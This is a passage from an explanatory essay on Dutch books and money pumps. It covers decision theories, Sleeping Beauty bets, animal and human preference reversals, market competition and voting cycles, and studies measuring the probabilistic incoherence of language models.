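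The criterion also doesn't protect against traders that take more than polynomial time. The algorithm needs more computing power than the traders do, because it has to work out how they would respond to different prices. An agent can therefore use this method against weaker opponents, but not against one with much more computing power than it has.

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm uses resources inefficiently and may take a very long time to reach good credences. They call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory doesn't provide useful estimates of how much computation a reasoner would need for a given task. So a computer program can eventually be safe from a very large class of bookies, but we don't know how long a real system would take to become so.

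A logical inductor also doesn't make decisions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose a similar criterion for agents that do. In each round, the agent chooses an option, predicts a reward between 0 and 1, and then receives the actual reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

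- In the long run, its predictions are no higher than its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent predicts, the agent keeps testing it by following its recommendations, and the total shortfall between the promises and the rewards grows without limit.

Suppose that in each round the agent can choose either a certain reward of 0.3 or a reward equal to a binary digit of pi that is too far out to calculate. One hypothesis always recommends the digit and predicts a reward of 0.49. When the agent tests this hypothesis, the digits average 0.5, so the rewards don't fall short of the prediction. The agent therefore can't keep predicting less than 0.49 for itself. Since its predictions can't exceed its rewards on average, its rewards must average at least 0.49, which requires choosing the digit most of the time.

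Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some option in every round guarantees a given reward, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least that high. So if the agent can always refuse to bet, its average loss to Dutch books approaches zero. But they say that no theory could specify what odds an agent should accept today on an unproved conjecture, so this agent may have to learn by losing money.

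Unlimited computing power wouldn't solve every problem of this kind. Suppose an agent can take either 50 cents or a box. The box contains $1 if the agent's program would choose the 50 cents, and nothing otherwise. No agent could know everything, including its own choice, and always choose the better option. If it knew it would take the 50 cents, the box would contain $1, and if it knew it would take the box, the box would be empty. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent learns to take the 50 cents, because a hypothesis that recommends this and predicts a reward of 50 cents is always right.

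### Bookies that predict their customers

Philosophers disagree about which credences an agent should use to calculate expected utility when the state of the world depends on someone's prediction of what the agent will do. Under evidential decision theory, the agent uses the credences it would have if it learned that it had chosen the act. Under causal decision theory, the agent treats the act as evidence only about things the act could cause, so it ignores what the act reveals about a prediction already made.

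*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who exploits this difference. She sells two boxes at $1 each, and a customer may buy one or neither. Yesterday she predicted what the customer would do and put $3 in each box she expected them not to buy. She and the customer both believe her predictions are right 75% of the time.

A customer who follows evidential decision theory reasons that the box they buy will contain money only if the seller was wrong. They therefore value buying a box at 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so they buy nothing.

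A customer who follows causal decision theory reasons that the money is already in place. The seller can't have predicted that the customer would buy both boxes, so at least one box contains $3. The customer's credences that each box contains money must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. They expect to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = 50 cents by buying that box, so they buy it. On average they lose 25 cents. Once they have paid, they also expect to lose 25 cents, because they know which box they bought and think it's probably empty.

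The customer still makes $2 a quarter of the time, so this isn't yet a Dutch book. The seller can turn it into one by making her prediction on Sunday, planning to offer the boxes on Tuesday, and offering on Monday to cancel the sale for 20 cents.

| Monday | Tuesday | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | No boxes on offer | 20 cents lost for certain |
| Refuse | Buy a box | 25 cents lost on average |
| Refuse | Buy nothing | Nothing lost |

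The customer knows on Monday that they will buy a box on Tuesday, and Oesterheld and Conitzer assume they can't commit in advance to not buying one. On Monday they treat the purchase as a future event that will cost them 25 cents on average, so they pay 20 cents to prevent it. Their credences are coherent throughout, but they still take a sure loss. Someone who followed evidential decision theory on Monday would also pay if they expected to follow causal decision theory on Tuesday.

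The seller can make do with any accuracy above 50%, rather than 75%, if she adjusts the prize. At 55%, for example, she could put $2.10 in each box she expects the customer not to buy. At least one box would still look worth 5 cents more than its price, but the customer would lose 5.5 cents on average.

People are often predictable to this degree. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. A seller with a copy of a deterministic program's code could predict its choices perfectly. A customer could protect themselves by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict, earning 50 cents on average. But if the seller could see the toss and empty the boxes in response, causal decision theory would advise against tossing it.

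A customer who follows the plan they would have committed to on Monday won't pay the 20 cents. In the original version, though, they have no earlier choice at which to make a plan, so they still buy a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a customer who has several sets of credences and judges each option by whichever set is least favourable to it. This customer buys nothing, because the first box is probably empty under one set and the second is probably empty under another.

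In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz replies that a better version of causal decision theory wouldn't recommend buying a box. On his version, an option has to look best at the moment of choosing it. Neither box does, since deciding on a box is evidence that it's empty. Buying nothing doesn't look best either, because then both boxes probably contain money. The customer should remain undecided, and will make money on average if the seller can't predict how the indecision will end. If the seller can predict this, no choice is stable, but Schwarz thinks buying nothing is still better than buying a box.

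He finds a case from Gallow harder to explain. A customer takes one of three boxes, and can then pay $60 to swap A for B, B for C, or C for A. A predictor has already foreseen which box the customer will end up with and left it empty. It put $100 in the next box in the cycle and a $100 debt in the remaining one.

Suppose the customer has taken A. If they're about to swap it for B, the predictor has put the debt in A and left B empty, so swapping makes them $100 better off for $60. If they're about to keep A, then A is empty and B contains $100, so swapping still looks $100 better. Causal decision theory therefore recommends swapping whatever the customer expects to do. If the predictor is never wrong, everyone who swaps ends up with an empty box and $60 less, while everyone who doesn't swap breaks even.

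Schwarz argues that the set-up is biased, because the predictor gives worse boxes to people who follow causal decision theory. That may mean they are not irrational, but they can still be exploited.

### Losses without a prediction

A mere correlation can have the same effect. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes an insurance problem in which more than 75% of smokers have a certain lesion and more than 75% of non-smokers don't. The lesion harms people only if they smoke. Smoking is worth $1 to someone without the lesion and costs someone with it $1 overall. After smoking, a person can take a bet that pays 50 cents if they have the lesion and loses $1.50 if they don't.

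| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | −$1.00 | +$1.00 |
| The bet | +$0.50 | −$1.50 |
| Total | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |

Suppose someone who follows causal decision theory starts with a credence of 0.4 that they have the lesion. Smoking looks worth 0.6 × $1 − 0.4 × $1 = 20 cents, so they smoke. Having smoked is evidence of the lesion, which raises their credence to, say, 0.8. The bet then looks worth 0.8 × $0.50 − 0.2 × $1.50 = 10 cents, so they take it and are certain to lose 50 cents overall, which they could have avoided by neither smoking nor betting.

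Evidential decision theory avoids this loss but recommends odd payments in other cases. In one Casper describes, an all-knowing blackmailer truthfully tells someone that either they will pay $100 or they have a lesion that will harm them later, but not both. Evidential decision theory recommends paying because paying is evidence that the person is healthy, even though paying doesn't improve their health.

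Casper hypothesizes that a highly capable AI system could have such a weakness permanently, because it would rarely or never matter in the system's ordinary work. This isn't an experimental finding, but it fits the earlier point that an agent has little reason to repair a flaw nobody exploits.

### Sleeping Beauty's bets

Memory loss creates another kind of Dutch book. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this, but when she wakes she can't tell what day it is.

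Philosophers disagree about what her credence in heads should be when she wakes. Some say 1/2, because she always knew she would wake up and so has learned nothing about the coin. Others say 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, about a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

Suppose her credence is 1/2. A bookie offers her a bet on Sunday and another each time she wakes. Each bet looks fair to her on its own.

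| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | −$15 | +$15 |
| Monday's bet | +$10 | −$10 |
| Tuesday's bet | None | −$10 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

The bookie doesn't need to know anything that Beauty doesn't, and could even sleep and wake on the same schedule.

With a credence of 1/3, Beauty would refuse the waking bet, because she would value it at ⅓ × $10 − ⅔ × $10, or about −$3.33. But she could also refuse it with a credence of 1/2 if she followed evidential decision theory. She has the same information each time she wakes, so accepting now is evidence that she also accepts on the other day. She would then value the bet at ½ × $10 − ½ × $20 = −$5.

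But she is exploitable again if she combines evidential decision theory with a credence of 1/3 in heads. Suppose each waking bet loses her $20 on heads and wins her $5 on tails. She counts the winnings from both tails wakings, so she values accepting at −⅓ × $20 + ⅔ × $10 = 0 and considers the bet fair. If Sunday's bet wins her $15 on heads and loses her $15 on tails, she loses $5 overall either way.

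So whether a credence is safe depends on the agent's decision theory. Against these bets, 1/2 is safe with evidential decision theory, and 1/3 is safe with causal decision theory. But causal decision theorists already lose money to the seller with the boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer also point to an earlier paper in which Conitzer used a scenario based on the Sleeping Beauty problem to construct a Dutch book against evidential decision theorists.

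### Infinitely many offers

Even an unpredictable agent with a perfect memory could lose to an infinite series of offers. The philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne imagine Satan cutting an apple into infinitely many slices and offering them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, so that he finishes in a finite time. Eve likes apple, but if she takes infinitely many slices she will have to leave Eden. Whatever she does about the other slices, taking one more can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, so she has a reason to take each slice. But if she takes them all, she loses Eden. She can't avoid this by reasoning backwards from the last offer, because there isn't one.

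The same thing can happen with ordinary bets and coherent credences. Suppose a machine will draw a whole number, with a probability of 1/2 for 1, 1/4 for 2, 1/8 for 3, and so on. A bookie offers an endless list of bets that begins like this:

| Bet | Agent loses | Agent wins | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if the number is 1 | $3 if it's 2 | 25 cents |
| 2 | $4 if the number is 2 | $9 if it's 3 | 12.5 cents |
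| 3 | $10 if the number is 3 | $21 if it's 4 | 6.25 cents |

Each bet's possible loss is $1 more than the previous bet's possible win, and its possible win is $1 more than twice that loss. So every bet has a positive expected value, but an agent that accepts them all loses exactly $1 whatever number the machine draws. For example, if it draws 3, the agent wins $9 on the second bet and loses $10 on the third.

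Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne propose that the agent bind itself in advance. Eve could commit to taking the first million slices and no more, and the bettor could commit to stopping after the thousandth bet, for an expected gain of almost 50 cents. There is no best place to stop, since one more bet would always add a little, but stopping anywhere is better than never stopping. They conclude that an agent that can't bind itself suffers because of that inability, not because it is irrational, so infinite Dutch books don't show that anything is wrong with its credences.

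No real bookie could offer this series, because by the fortieth bet they would need to be able to pay out more than $3 trillion. Bales similarly leaves infinite series out of his discussion of AI, because only finite series are relevant to predicting what real systems will do.

Refusing every offer would keep an agent safe from every bookie, but any agent that trades is safe only from some. Whether a bookie can exploit the agent depends on how much the bookie can compute, how well it can predict the agent, how many offers it can make, and how the agent turns its credences into choices. For example, a company's trading system might be safe from customers with laptops but still lose money to a rival with a bigger computer and a copy of the system's code.

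## Have animals, people and firms become unexploitable?

Animals have competed for food for hundreds of millions of years, and firms that waste too much money go out of business. If such pressure makes agents unexploitable, some animals or firms should be unexploitable by now. Bales considers both for this reason and is doubtful, though he calls these arguments "handwavey".

### Animals

Bales cites the psychologist Keith Stanovich's observation that people violate the expected utility axioms, while many other animals come close to satisfying them. If that's right, greater intelligence has gone along with greater exploitability. One possible reason is that intelligent animals respond to more features of a situation. A pigeon choosing between two pieces of bread may care only about their size. A dinner guest who doesn't want to look greedy might take the medium slice of cake when a larger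 one is on the plate, but the small slice when the medium one is the largest left. Someone who recorded only the sizes would think the guest's preferences between small and medium were inconsistent.

The comparison may be unfair to people. Biologists have found that honeybees and gray jays also violate the axioms, because their choice between two options can depend on what else is available. Experimenters tend to give animals simple choices between foods, so some of the difference may come from the tests.

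Natural selection can even favour cyclic choices. The biologists Alasdair Houston and John McNamara and their colleagues have built mathematical models in which an animal that forages as efficiently as possible violates transitivity. This can happen because the animal's current options also carry information about what it will find next.

To see how, imagine a bird that can't look for other food while it eats. In a rich wood, it misses out on 1 unit of energy from elsewhere for each minute it eats. In a poor wood, it misses out on only 0.5 units a minute.

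| Food | Energy | Eating time | Net gain, rich wood | Net gain, poor wood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 2.0 | 1 minute | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Berry | 2.8 | 2 minutes | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Nut | 3.6 | 3 minutes | 0.6 | 2.1 |

Suppose berries grow only in rich woods, and when the bird sees a seed and a nut but no berry, the wood is poor. The bird should then choose a seed over a berry, a berry over a nut, and a nut over a seed. A bird with one fixed ranking of the three foods would get at least one of these choices wrong and gather less energy.

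An experimenter could exploit the bird by carrying berries into a poor wood, if the bird forgot each berry as soon as it was out of sight. Nobody does this in the wild, so there is no selection pressure to remove the cycle. A bird that could inspect and modify itself wouldn't want to remove it either, because its choices are consistent once we count a seed in a rich wood and one in a poor wood as different outcomes. It might want a better memory, which would stop the experimenter from exploiting it without changing what it normally eats.

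### Running money pumps on people

In 1968, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reported that people often choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Economists call this preference reversal. Kim and Hoffman (2018), in *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, used two typical bets. The safer one has a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The long shot has an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Of 35 people, 16 chose the safer bet and priced the two bets differently. Nine of those 16 asked for more money to give up the long shot.

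Suppose someone prefers the safer bet to the long shot, but values the safer bet at $4 and the long shot at $6. An experimenter can sell them the long shot for $6, swap it for the safer bet, and then buy the safer bet back for $4. They end up with neither bet and $2 less than they started with.

In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (1990), Chu and Chu made people go through losing trades like these whenever their choices and prices were inconsistent. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reports that the participants quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit. They also avoided reversals on new pairs of bets.

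Cherry, Crocker and Shogren's *Rationality spillovers* (2003) then tested whether the lesson carried over to choices where nobody would run a money pump. It did, even when the choices were hypothetical and the prizes were experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. People became consistent mainly by lowering the price they put on the long shot. In the example, someone who cut that price from $6 to $3.50 would gain 50 cents from the experimenter's three trades.

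In a 2007 follow-up, Cherry and Shogren explained money pumps with hypothetical examples and took no money from anyone. Loomes and colleagues report that this produced the same effects. This is the most encouraging result here for the idea that an agent could repair itself before anyone exploits it, because the participants changed their answers after only hearing how a money pump works. But the experimenters chose the lesson and taught it just before the test, and the participants hadn't looked for flaws in their preferences on their own.

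It's also unclear how much coherence they learned. Cherry and Shogren found that participants who had real or hypothetical experience of money pumps tended to put lower values on unlikely prizes in other settings too. Someone who simply became suspicious of long shots would escape this pump without becoming more consistent about anything else.

Loomes and colleagues doubt that such experiments explain much about everyday behaviour, because people rarely meet an open money pump outside a confidence trick. They suggest that people avoid these tricks with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers on the doorstep. The warehouse system's refusal to trade with strangers gave it similar protection without making its preferences any less cyclic.

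### Markets without money pumps

Ordinary markets put milder pressure on people, and Loomes and colleagues tested its effect on 175 students in 33 trading groups. The students traded two bets, a safer one with an 81% chance of £4 and a long shot with a 19% chance of £18. They bid for each bet in one series of auctions and offered it for sale in another, each lasting six rounds. The middle bid or offer in the group set the price. After each round, the students learned the price and whether they had traded. At the end they chose between the two bets, and the experimenters picked one decision at random to carry out for real money.

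| Inconsistent students | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet, asked more for the long shot | 49 | 42 |
| Chose the long shot, asked more for the safer bet | 10 | 19 |
| Chose the safer bet, bid more for the long shot | 39 | 41 |
| Chose the long shot, bid more for the safer bet | 10 | 12 |

The total number of inconsistencies rose slightly, from 59 to 61 for selling prices and from 49 to 53 for buying prices. However, another anomaly shrank. In the first round, students asked on average £1.46 more to sell the long shot than they would pay to buy it. By the sixth round, the gap was 53 pence.

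Loomes and colleagues had hypothesised that markets correct only the errors that cost people something. Suppose a bet is worth £3 to a student who bids £5. If the price turns out to be £4, she overpays by £1 and has a reason to bid less next time. If the price is £2, she still gets a good deal, and if it's £6, she doesn't buy, so in either case she has no reason to change her bid.

Asking more to sell than you would pay to buy makes you harder to exploit, as the 5-cent margins did in the horse race. So the auctions reduced an anomaly that gives some protection against money pumps, but left the reversals that a money pump could use about as common as before. Nobody was exploiting those reversals, so the result fits the view that agents respond to losses they actually suffer.

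A weakness of the experiment is that students chose between the bets only once. Loomes and colleagues doubt that repeating the choice would have helped, because people in other experiments have become more cautious as they made more choices between bets. If the students had done the same, more of them would have chosen the safer bet, which would have increased the usual kind of reversal.

Some earlier evidence was more favourable to markets. James Cox and David Grether found that reversals became less frequent and less one-sided in repeated auctions where people sold bets and the second-lowest offer set the price. Loomes and colleagues suspect that people were partly copying the prices they saw. The second-lowest offer is usually below the typical one, so people who follow it will lower their own offers, probably most for the long shot, whose worth is harder to judge. Their prices would then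 match their choices better even if they had learned nothing about consistency.

Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies*, ran two experiments on repeated markets and found little sign of such copying. Instead, people lowered their bids after bad results. The usual reversal disappeared after a moderate amount of trading, but with more trading people began to make the opposite mistake, choosing the long shot while putting a higher price on the safer bet. A researcher who stopped the experiment just after the usual reversal disappeared could wrongly conclude that the market had made people coherent.

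Kim and Hoffman had another 42 people watch the experimenters play each bet ten times before making any decisions. Of those who then chose the safer bet and priced the two differently, seven out of 26 (27%) asked more for the long shot, compared with 56% in the group that hadn't watched. But those who chose the safer bet after watching wanted an average of $5.16 to sell it, although it never pays more than $4. Turning down $4.50 for that bet is a dominated strategy. Some participants may have misunderstood the pricing task, since nine of the 77 gave answers such as refusing a high price for a bet but accepting a low one.

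Years of experience don't remove every such mistake either. Loomes and colleagues cite field studies by John List at sports card markets, where the gap between buying and selling prices was smallest among the most experienced traders. Yet even professional dealers showed a "more is less" effect, valuing a collection less when it had something extra in it.

### When exploiters compete

Competition between sellers can also protect an incoherent person from exploitation. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, imagines someone who believes that eating an apple will save their life, and so would pay $10 million for one. The mistake costs them nothing, because competing shops sell apples to everyone at the usual price. But if they believe that only one farm's apples will work, and the farmer knows it, the farmer can charge them as much as they are willing to pay.

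The same applies to Dutch books. In another of Laibson's examples, told here with rice, a consumer has 3 kilos to eat on day 1, 2 on day 2 and 1 on day 3. She always counts later days for half as much as today. If c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts for the three days, she ranks plans as follows (this is equivalent to adding up logarithms, as Laibson does):

- on day 1, by c₁ × √(c₂ × c₃);
- on day 2, by c₂ × √c₃.

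On day 1 she gives days 2 and 3 equal weight and wrongly expects to do the same on day 2. A monopolist who knows she is mistaken makes her one offer each day.

| Plan | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| After the monopolist's first offer | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| After the monopolist's second offer | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 |

On day 1, the original plan and the first offer both score about 4.24, so an extra grain of rice would be enough to make her accept. She accepts and eats her 2.91 kilos. On day 2, she cares more about eating right away. Keeping her 1.46 kilos for each remaining day scores about 1.76, and so does the second offer. She accepts again and ends up with less rice on every day than under the original plan.

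Now suppose many traders compete to serve her and will exchange rice on one day for the same amount on another. On day 1 she moves half a kilo from day 2 to day 3, which gives her 3, 1.5 and 1.5 kilos. On day 2 she moves it back, which restores her original 3, 2 and 1. She has completed the cycle without losing any rice, because a trader who tried to keep some would have lost her business to another.

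Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a general version of this. In a competitive market, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with, whatever they believe about their own future behaviour. The theorem assumes that preferences are separable over time, so that what someone ate yesterday doesn't affect how much they enjoy eating today. It also assumes that the market is in equilibrium, with supply matching demand at the going prices, but an equilibrium may not exist when people's preferences change over time. Gabrieli and Ghosal give an example where no prices can balance supply and demand if everyone correctly foresees what will happen.

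Fees weaken the protection. If the consumer had to pay for each exchange, making the first one and then undoing it would leave her with less rice than she started with. In an earlier version of their paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) find that with such costs, Dutch books are plausible only when people mispredict their own behaviour. A consumer who knew she would undo the first exchange would not make it, and so would avoid both fees.

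Competition also leaves some bad outcomes in place. Suppose the consumer understands herself perfectly and starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 kilos for days 1, 2 and 3. She knows that on day 2 she'll rearrange what's left so that day 2 gets twice as much as day 3. If she eats 2.5 kilos on day 1, she'll end up with about 2.33 and 1.17 on days 2 and 3, which scores 4.12. If she eats 3 kilos on day 1, she'll have 2 and 1, which scores 4.24, so she eats 3.

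But the plan she started with scored 4.33, and she would have preferred it on day 2 and day 3 as well. She hasn't fallen for a Dutch book, because she ate more on day 1, but trading has made her worse off by her standards on each of the three days. To prevent this, she would have to bind herself on day 1 to a plan that nobody would help her undo.

A protected consumer also has less reason to change, and her suppliers may have no reason to help her. Laibson describes banks that charge hidden fees. Suppose an account costs a bank $100 a year to run, half its customers pay $90 in fees they didn't foresee, and the rest avoid the fees with $10 worth of effort. Competition pushes the advertised price down to $55, because the fees bring in an average of $45 per customer. An honest rival could explain the hidden fees and offer an account without them for $100. But customers who understood the explanation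 would stay with their bank, because they could now avoid the fees too, and $55 plus $10 worth of effort is still less than $100. Being mistaken about fees doesn't make these customers incoherent, but firms could also lack an incentive to teach people about their incoherence.

Competition may not protect an AI system in this way. It protects the consumer in Laibson's example because any trader can see what she wants and make her a better offer. An adversary with the only stolen copy of a system's code would know something that its rivals don't, so it would be more like the monopolist.

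### Which traders survive?

Competition might also produce coherent agents by driving out incoherent ones. Suppose Ana and Ben each start with $100 and bet on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Ana's credence in heads is 0.6 and Ben's is 0.5. Before every toss, they both bet all their money, dividing it between heads and tails in proportion to their credences. They then split the pot in proportion to how much each bet on the winning side.

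Each time the coin lands heads, the ratio of Ana's money to Ben's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. Each time it lands tails, the ratio is multiplied by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the ratio is

1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰ ≈ 7.5

so Ana has about $176 and Ben has $24. After 1,000 tosses with 600 heads, Ben has less than a thousandth of a cent.

The economists Alvaro Sandroni, Lawrence Blume and David Easley have proved similar results for markets in general. If traders can bet on every event that matters to them and are equally patient, those with accurate beliefs gradually take over the wealth of those without. Blume and Easley also showed that this can fail when traders can't bet on some events.

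Ben's credences are perfectly coherent, though, so he does badly because he is wrong about the coin. An incoherent trader could easily do better. Someone with credences of 0.72 in heads and 0.48 in tails, who divided their money in those proportions, would put 60% on heads and 40% on tails, and so would do exactly as well as Ana.

Patience can matter more than accuracy or coherence. If Ana spent 3% of her money after each toss and Ben spent nothing, then after the same 100 tosses she would have 36 cents for every dollar of his. A trading system that modified itself to survive in such a market would have good reason to improve its forecasts and spend less, but it would have reason to become coherent only where its incoherence affected its bets.

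### A board that votes in circles

Companies are under pressure to make good decisions, yet many boards decide by majority vote. Bales gives the example of a three-member board in which each member has transitive preferences. Suppose the board is choosing between payroll systems X, Y and Z.

| Member | Favourite | Middle | Least liked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

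X beats Y because Alice and Bob outvote Carol, Y beats Z because Bob and Carol outvote Alice, and Z beats X because Carol and Alice outvote Bob. If each majority thinks its change is worth $10,000, a salesman who charges that much per change could persuade the company to switch from X to Z, then to Y, and then back to X. The company would lose $30,000, and all three members would rather have kept X and the money.

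Bales presumes that boards keep majority voting because this kind of exploitation isn't a serious problem, or because the benefits of voting outweigh it. Cycles may be uncommon. If each member ranked three options at random, a cycle would arise in only one case out of 18. The salesman would also have to know how the members ranked the systems and get three separate votes onto the agenda. The board could stop him by refusing to reopen a decision for a year.

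The obvious alternatives have drawbacks too. If Alice made every decision, the company's choices would be transitive, but nobody could overrule her when she was wrong. If every change required a unanimous vote, the board would have preference gaps like John and David's over pizza, and it could never switch between these systems.

Bales sees a similar problem in democracies, which compete with other countries for economic and military power. One government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X. A dictator's preferences can also change, but Bales thinks the problem is probably worse where elections are frequent. Like boards, democracies show that successful institutions can be exploitable in principle. They are weaker evidence about how much such institutions lose by being exploitable, because nobody has measured the losses from these cycles against the benefits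 of voting.

Boards are a useful comparison for self-modifying AI systems because, unlike animals and most people, they can read their own decision rules and often change them. Many boards keep majority voting, which counts against the idea that an agent will remove any exploitable flaw it can find, although law and custom may limit what boards can change.

A board might also fail to agree on the repair. Suppose the members wanted to put one person in charge of choosing the payroll system. Alice would choose Z, Bob would choose X and Carol would choose Y, so a majority would prefer Bob to Carol, Carol to Alice, and Alice to Bob. An AI system made up of several subagents could face the same kind of cycle if it used majority votes to decide how to reform itself.

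## Do AI systems become less exploitable through training?

An AI system can become less exploitable without choosing to, because its developers can change it through training. A language model first learns to predict text by assigning probabilities to the words that might come next in a passage. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty that depends on the probability it gave to the words that actually followed. This penalty is a proper scoring rule, so the training could make the model harder to exploit even if its developers never think about Dutch books. Developers then usually train the model further to answer questions and complete tasks.

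A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster minimizes its expected penalty by stating its real credence. Language models mostly train on a logarithmic rule, but the Brier score is easier to calculate. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the chance of rain is 70%, the average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7 and 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25 for a forecast of 0.9.

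Proper scoring rules also penalise incoherence. An agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain gets a total penalty of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, it would get 0.50. So training that scores both forecasts pushes the agent towards coherence, but only weakly.

But the rule scores each answer separately, without comparing answers to different wordings of the same question. This wouldn't matter if the target were always the truth, since both answers would move towards it, but when a model learns from text, the target is whatever the author wrote.

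### One claim at two prices

Suppose a model is trained on equal amounts of text from two writers, one who always asserts a certain claim and one who always denies it. The first writes formally 60% of the time and informally 40% of the time, while the second does the reverse. A formal passage therefore has a 60% chance of coming from the writer who asserts the claim. A model that fits the text perfectly will give the claim a credence of 0.6 in formal passages and 0.4 in informal ones.

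Suppose the model answers users' questions with these credences. A bookie asks informally and pays the model 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. The bookie then asks formally and sells the ticket back to the model for 60 cents. The model loses 20 cents whether or not the claim is true.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) uses an example of this kind to prove that more data and larger models can't remove the problem, because the model in the example already fits its training text perfectly. Dragonevskiy agrees that the style of a passage is evidence about who wrote it, but points out that a user's choice to ask informally is no evidence about the claim. The proof covers only training on text. Later training that rewards true answers might remove the problem, at least for questions whose answers developers can check.

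To measure such losses, Dragonevskiy limits the bookie to bets on at most k logically related statements. With k = 2, the bookie can bet on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in two wordings. With k = 3, it can also use "A", "B" and "A and B". The bookie may trade one $1 ticket in total, split however it likes, and the model's exploitability is the largest profit the bookie can guarantee. Limiting k keeps the calculation manageable, since checking many credences for coherence can take far too much computation.

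This profit equals the largest violation of coherence in any such group of statements, where a violation is the smallest amount by which the model could adjust its credences to make them coherent. If a model has credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, the bookie sells it half a ticket on each, receives 60 cents and pays out 50. The profit is 10 cents, and lowering each credence by 0.1 would make the model coherent. The two-author model also scores 0.1, because its 20-cent loss required a whole ticket in each direction.

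Dragonevskiy then tested four small models on claims such as that one mountain is higher than another. The models had to answer yes or no in Russian in one format and true or false in English in another. The model sizes below are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

| Model | Exploitability within a format (median) | Same claim in two formats (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.024 | 0.151 |
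| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.000 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.0001 | 0.064 |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 0.019 | 0.070 |

Before the test, Dragonevskiy set 0.05 as the threshold below which within-format losses would be too small to matter, and all four models' losses were below it. The comparison between formats came from a later analysis of the same data, so it is weaker evidence, but it fits the two-author example and shows no steady improvement with model size.

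The largest Qwen model was nearly coherent about capital cities but scored 0.43 on the heights of mountains. A model with a credence of 0.93 in both a claim and its negation would get that score. The Qwen model's low score elsewhere is less impressive than it looks, because it gave almost every claim a credence near 0 or 1. A model that confidently accepts a claim and rejects its negation is coherent even if it is wrong about both.

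### Forecasts from separate chats

Researchers have made similar measurements on forecasts. Paleka and colleagues' *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) imagines that the model's credences are the opening prices of an automated dealer, which raises the price of a ticket as people buy it. A bookie's profit is therefore limited even if it can trade as much as it likes. For credences a in a claim and b in its negation, the largest profit it can guarantee works out as

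−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

in dollars, for a dealer with a $1 subsidy. Credences of 0.6 and 0.6 lose 4.1 cents. Credences of 0.55 and 0.55 lose 1 cent, which is the level at which a model fails the check. The measure is stricter about extreme forecasts. Credences of 0.99 and 0.11 also add up to 1.1, but they lose 5.7 cents.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, ran a larger test on fifteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They showed each model a stock's returns over the previous 60 days and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. They asked 14 such questions for each of 100 cases, using a new session for each question, and calculated the best set of bets against the answers. They used Dragonevskiy's measure of profit, but let the bookie bet on all 14 events at once.

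In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other. The first two add up to 0.7833. A bookie could buy a third of a ticket on each, sell a third of a ticket on the combination, and make 1.1 cents for certain.

The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Models with more accurate forecasts were usually more coherent, with a rank correlation of 0.91. We'd expect this if training for accuracy also removed incoherence, but the models differed in many other ways. Newer models weren't always better, since GPT-OSS-120B came out in August 2025, well before several of the models it beat.

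Andrews and Sarkar ran further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B alone:

- Asking about all 14 events in one query reduced the profit almost to zero.
- Adding joint questions about two stocks increased it.
- Telling the model to start from the frequencies of past returns increased it.
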